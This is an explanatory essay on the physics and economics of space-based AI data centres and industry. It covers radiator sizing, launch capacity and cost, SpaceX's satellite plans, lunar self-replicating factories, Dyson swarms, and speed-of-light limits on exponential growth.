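An ideal radiator emits σAT⁴ watts, where A is the radiating area in square metres, T is the temperature in kelvin and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per K⁴. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (Van Berkel, 2026) applies this formula at 370 K, a temperature that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says AI chips can tolerate. Each square metre then radiates 1,063 watts, so radiating one gigawatt of heat requires 0.94 square kilometres of surface. A flat panel radiates from both sides, so it needs to be only half that size, or 0.47 square kilometres.

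| Radiator temperature | Radiating area for 1 GW | Two-sided panel |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27°C) | 2.2 km² | 1.1 km² |
| 330 K (57°C) | 1.5 km² | 0.74 km² |
| 370 K (97°C) | 0.94 km² | 0.47 km² |
| 600 K (327°C) | 0.14 km² | 0.07 km² |

Real radiators would be somewhat larger, because they emit less heat than perfect ones and absorb heat from the Sun and the Earth. But the solar panels for one gigawatt would cover about 2.5 square kilometres, so even cool radiators would be smaller than the panels.

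*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips across the back of the solar panels, so that the panels also serve as the radiator. A panel that absorbed 90 percent of the sunlight and radiated heat from both sides 90 percent as well as a perfect radiator would settle at about 58°C. Cooling is therefore physically possible, and the main engineering difficulties are weight and moving heat from the chips to the radiator.

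### Launch capacity in 2026

Rockets launched a record 3,194 tonnes of payload in 2025, according to *Satellite statistics* on the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's website, Jonathan's Space Pages. *Global Orbital Space Launches*, by the consultancy BryceTech, gives about 2,700 tonnes for the same year. McDowell counted 2,539 tonnes in 2024, so by his count launch mass grew by 26 percent, a rate that would double it every three years. But by late September 2026 rockets had launched 2,121 tonnes, a pace about 10 percent below that of 2025.

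Launch prices fell steeply and then stopped falling. In its stock-market prospectus, SpaceX (2026) cites NASA figures of $18,500 a kilogram for the historical average and $2,700 for the first Falcon 9 in 2010. The Falcon 9 now has a list price of about $74 million, according to Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure*. That is at least $3,200 a kilogram with a full load. SpaceX aims for less than $185 a kilogram with Starship and has publicly mentioned $100.

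Starship has reached orbit only twice, according to *Starmind* (Canales, 2026). US authorities have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year. With full loads, those launches would carry 14,500 tonnes a year, about two doublings above the 2025 total. SpaceX wants to add 100 GW of orbital computing a year, which it says would require about a million tonnes a year, or eight doublings above the 2025 total.

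### Data centres in orbit

Computing is the easiest industry to move into space, because computers use a lot of power for their weight and their product is data. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025 and used it to train a small language model. The company has since raised $250 million. Google planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027, and the rocket company Blue Origin has applied to launch up to 51,600 data-centre satellites.

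SpaceX has the largest plan. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licensed it to launch up to a million Starmind data-centre satellites (Riley 2026, *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers*). The first must be working by November 2033 and all of them by 2040. Musk has said the first could reach orbit in the third quarter of 2027. The FCC has accepted SpaceX's debris-avoidance plan only for satellites below 600 km, and most of the planned orbital bands are higher. If each satellite used 100 kilowatts, a million of them would use 0.1 TW, or half a percent of the world's present energy use.

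#### What they would cost

The energy for a one-gigawatt data centre on the ground costs about $0.6 billion a year, according to van Berkel, while building the centre costs $35 to $60 billion, so free sunlight in orbit would save fairly little. Satellites with the same power would weigh 10,000 tonnes at SpaceX's target of 100 kilowatts per tonne, and would last about five years. Launching them would cost less than the energy they saved only if the launch price fell below $300 a kilogram. At today's $3,200, the launches would cost $32 billion, nearly as much as building a cheap data centre on the ground. Putting the computers in orbit would also save land and cooling plant, but the satellites would need their own solar panels and radiators.

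The weight target is optimistic. Van Berkel's figures for SpaceX's next internet satellite imply 50 kilowatts per tonne, before adding AI chips. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) uses the equivalent of about 25 kilowatts per tonne in one cost calculation, and that figure would lower the $300 threshold to $75. It concludes that orbital data centres would work but couldn't generally compete for customers on Earth unless satellites became much lighter and cheaper to build and launch.

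Google's researchers are more hopeful. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) estimates that at $200 a kilogram, launching a satellite would cost about as much per unit of power as electricity on the ground. It projects a launch price of about $300 a kilogram by the mid-2030s if 104,000 tonnes are launched first, more than twice all the payload rockets have ever carried. Canales compared four independent cost models, which put orbital computing at about 1.5 to more than 3 times the cost of computing on the ground. Canales used to work at Viasat, a satellite company that opposed SpaceX's licence, but others built the models.

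Training large AI models in orbit would be harder than running finished ones, because the chips must constantly exchange data during training. Van Berkel compared 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites linked by lasers. At least 4,000 cables connect one half of the racks to the other, while roughly 90 to 400 laser links connect the two halves of the satellite group.

Old satellites also burn up in the atmosphere, which destroys recyclable metal and leaves aluminium oxide particles. In a simulation by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, 10,000 tonnes of satellites burning up each year changed temperatures in parts of the upper atmosphere by about 1.5°C. SpaceX's goal would eventually mean 100 times that mass burning up each year.

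### Whether rockets could keep up

If energy use on Earth doubled every year, waste heat would cause about 1 K of warming after roughly five doublings. If all further growth then took place in orbit, the next year's growth would be about 640 TW. At 100 kilowatts per tonne, the equipment for it would weigh 6.4 billion tonnes, two million times the mass that rockets launched in 2025. Launch capacity would have to double 21 times while the rest of the economy doubled five times.

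The table shows how often launch capacity would have to double to be ready when each limit arrived.

| Limit on Earth | 3 percent growth | 30 percent growth | Yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 K of warming (5 doublings) | Every 7 years | Every 7 months | Every 3 months |
| Solar panels on nearly all land (8 doublings) | Every 10 years | Every 10 months | Every 4 months |
| Waste heat that would boil the oceans (10 doublings) | Every 11 years | Every 11 months | Every 5 months |

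The mass launched into space has recently doubled about every three years. That pace would be more than fast enough for an economy growing 3 percent a year, but far too slow for one growing 30 percent.

A fast-growing economy could put much more effort into rockets, though. Launching 6.4 billion tonnes a year would take 64 million Starship flights. If every rocket flew once a day, this would require 175,000 rockets containing about 70 million tonnes of steel, or 4 percent of what the world now makes in a year. An economy 32 times today's size could build that fleet. Fuel would be the larger problem, because the flights would burn about 20 times as much methane as the gas industry now produces. Unless factories made the methane from carbon dioxide in the air, burning it would add over four times as much carbon dioxide to the atmosphere as the energy sector now emits.

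Daily flights are also far beyond current experience. SpaceX's most-used Falcon 9 booster has been reused 34 times. Most industry would be harder to launch than computers. The copper alone in today's economy weighs about 27 kg per kilowatt of energy use, nearly three times the target weight per kilowatt for an entire SpaceX satellite. So rockets might extend the growth of computing by a few doublings, but they couldn't plausibly move the rest of industry off Earth in time.

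### Building with lunar and asteroid rock

Factories that used material already in space would need few launches from Earth. Leaving the Moon takes only 2.8 megajoules per kilogram. Because the Moon has no air, an electric track called a mass driver could throw cargo into space without fuel. SpaceX plans to build one, though its prospectus also says that lunar manufacturing and asteroid mining do not exist today. Space probes have so far brought back about 127 grams of asteroid material.

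Lunar soil is rich in oxygen, silicon, aluminium and iron but contains little carbon or copper, so lunar factories would probably use aluminium wire. Metallic asteroids contain at least 5 percent nickel but only a few hundredths of a percent copper, less than the copper ore now mined on Earth.

Sending the products to Earth would bring back much of the heat problem. Goods arriving from the Moon or an asteroid release about 63 megajoules of heat per kilogram as they slow down, more than the 54 megajoules needed to smelt a kilogram of aluminium. Moving industry into space therefore reduces heating on Earth mainly when the products stay in space or, like data, have no mass.

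#### NASA's self-copying factory

In a 1980 summer study, published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, NASA engineers and academics designed a lunar factory that could copy itself. A 100-tonne "seed" of robots, solar panels and processing equipment would use about 2 megawatts and turn lunar soil into a second factory within a year. The team thought the factory could make 90 to 96 percent of its own parts by mass and would import the rest, such as computer chips.

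If just 5 percent of each new factory came from Earth, the world's 2025 launch capacity could supply only about nine doublings, even if reaching the Moon were as easy as reaching low orbit. After that, either launches would also have to double every year or the factories would have to make their own chips.

The factories would also start very small. At one doubling a year, a single seed would take about 23 years to reach today's world energy use. An Earth economy growing at the same pace would hit its heat limit long before then. Landing 1,000 seeds would save ten years. Philip Metzger and colleagues (2013) proposed a smaller start, with 12 tonnes of simple machines that would make a growing share of their own parts over about 20 years. No one has tested either plan at full scale.

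#### Dismantling Mercury

The philosophers Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg described a much larger project in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013). Robots would take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. They assumed that:

- the robots begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury
- the collectors turn a third of the sunlight into usable energy, and a tenth of that goes into lifting rock
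- half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors
- turning rock into working collectors takes five years

On these assumptions, the robots would finish in 31 years and do most of the work in the last four. That is about 55 doublings, or one every seven months.

The result depends largely on the five-year delay. Collectors surrounding the Sun at Mercury's distance would weigh about 4 kg per square metre, and the energy set aside for lifting could raise enough rock to replace each one in two or three days. At that rate, the delay formula r = g × e^(−rT) gives a total of about 40 years, fairly close to Armstrong and Sandberg's 31. A one-year delay would cut the total to about 11 years, and a 20-year delay would raise it to about 125. Armstrong and Sandberg chose five years as a plausible figure and didn't design the factories, so their calculation shows that Mercury has enough material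 and energy but gives little indication of how soon anyone could build the collectors.

### The Sun's output and the speed of light

The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 19 trillion times the power people now use. Nachtrieb and Smith call this the "Dyson Limit". Reaching it would take 44 doublings of energy use, 31 more than reaching the amount of sunlight that the Earth intercepts. They write that if AI's energy demand keeps growing, "building solar collection in space is the obvious next step". Smith works at Blue Origin, which would profit from that step.

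Further growth would require other stars. Suppose an economy used all the starlight within a distance X of the Sun. If stars are spread evenly, its energy supply is proportional to X³, so growing at a rate r means that X must grow at r/3. The edge would then move outward at rX/3, which can't exceed the speed of light c. Exponential growth must therefore end by the time

X = 3c / r

| Ceiling | Years at 3 percent | Years at 30 percent | Years with yearly doubling |
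|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun's whole output | 1,020 | 102 | 44 |
| Expansion at the speed of light | 1,340 | 111 | 45 |

If resources are spread evenly through space, an economy expanding outward at the speed of light could sustain 3 percent annual growth until it reached a radius of 100 light-years, a region with many thousands of stars. If the economy doubled every year, the limit would be only 4.3 light-years, roughly the distance to the nearest star, so exponential growth would end almost as soon as the economy used all the Sun's energy. Real spacecraft would be slower than light. At a tenth of light speed, even an economy growing 30 percent a year could not sustain that rate until it reached another star.

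If an economy kept expanding in all directions at the speed of light, its energy supply would grow with the cube of time, so each doubling of that supply would take longer than the last. From a radius of 1,000 light-years, the next doubling would take about 260 years and the one after that about 330. Growth would slow further as the sphere outgrew the thickness of the galaxy's disc, because most of the new space would contain few stars.
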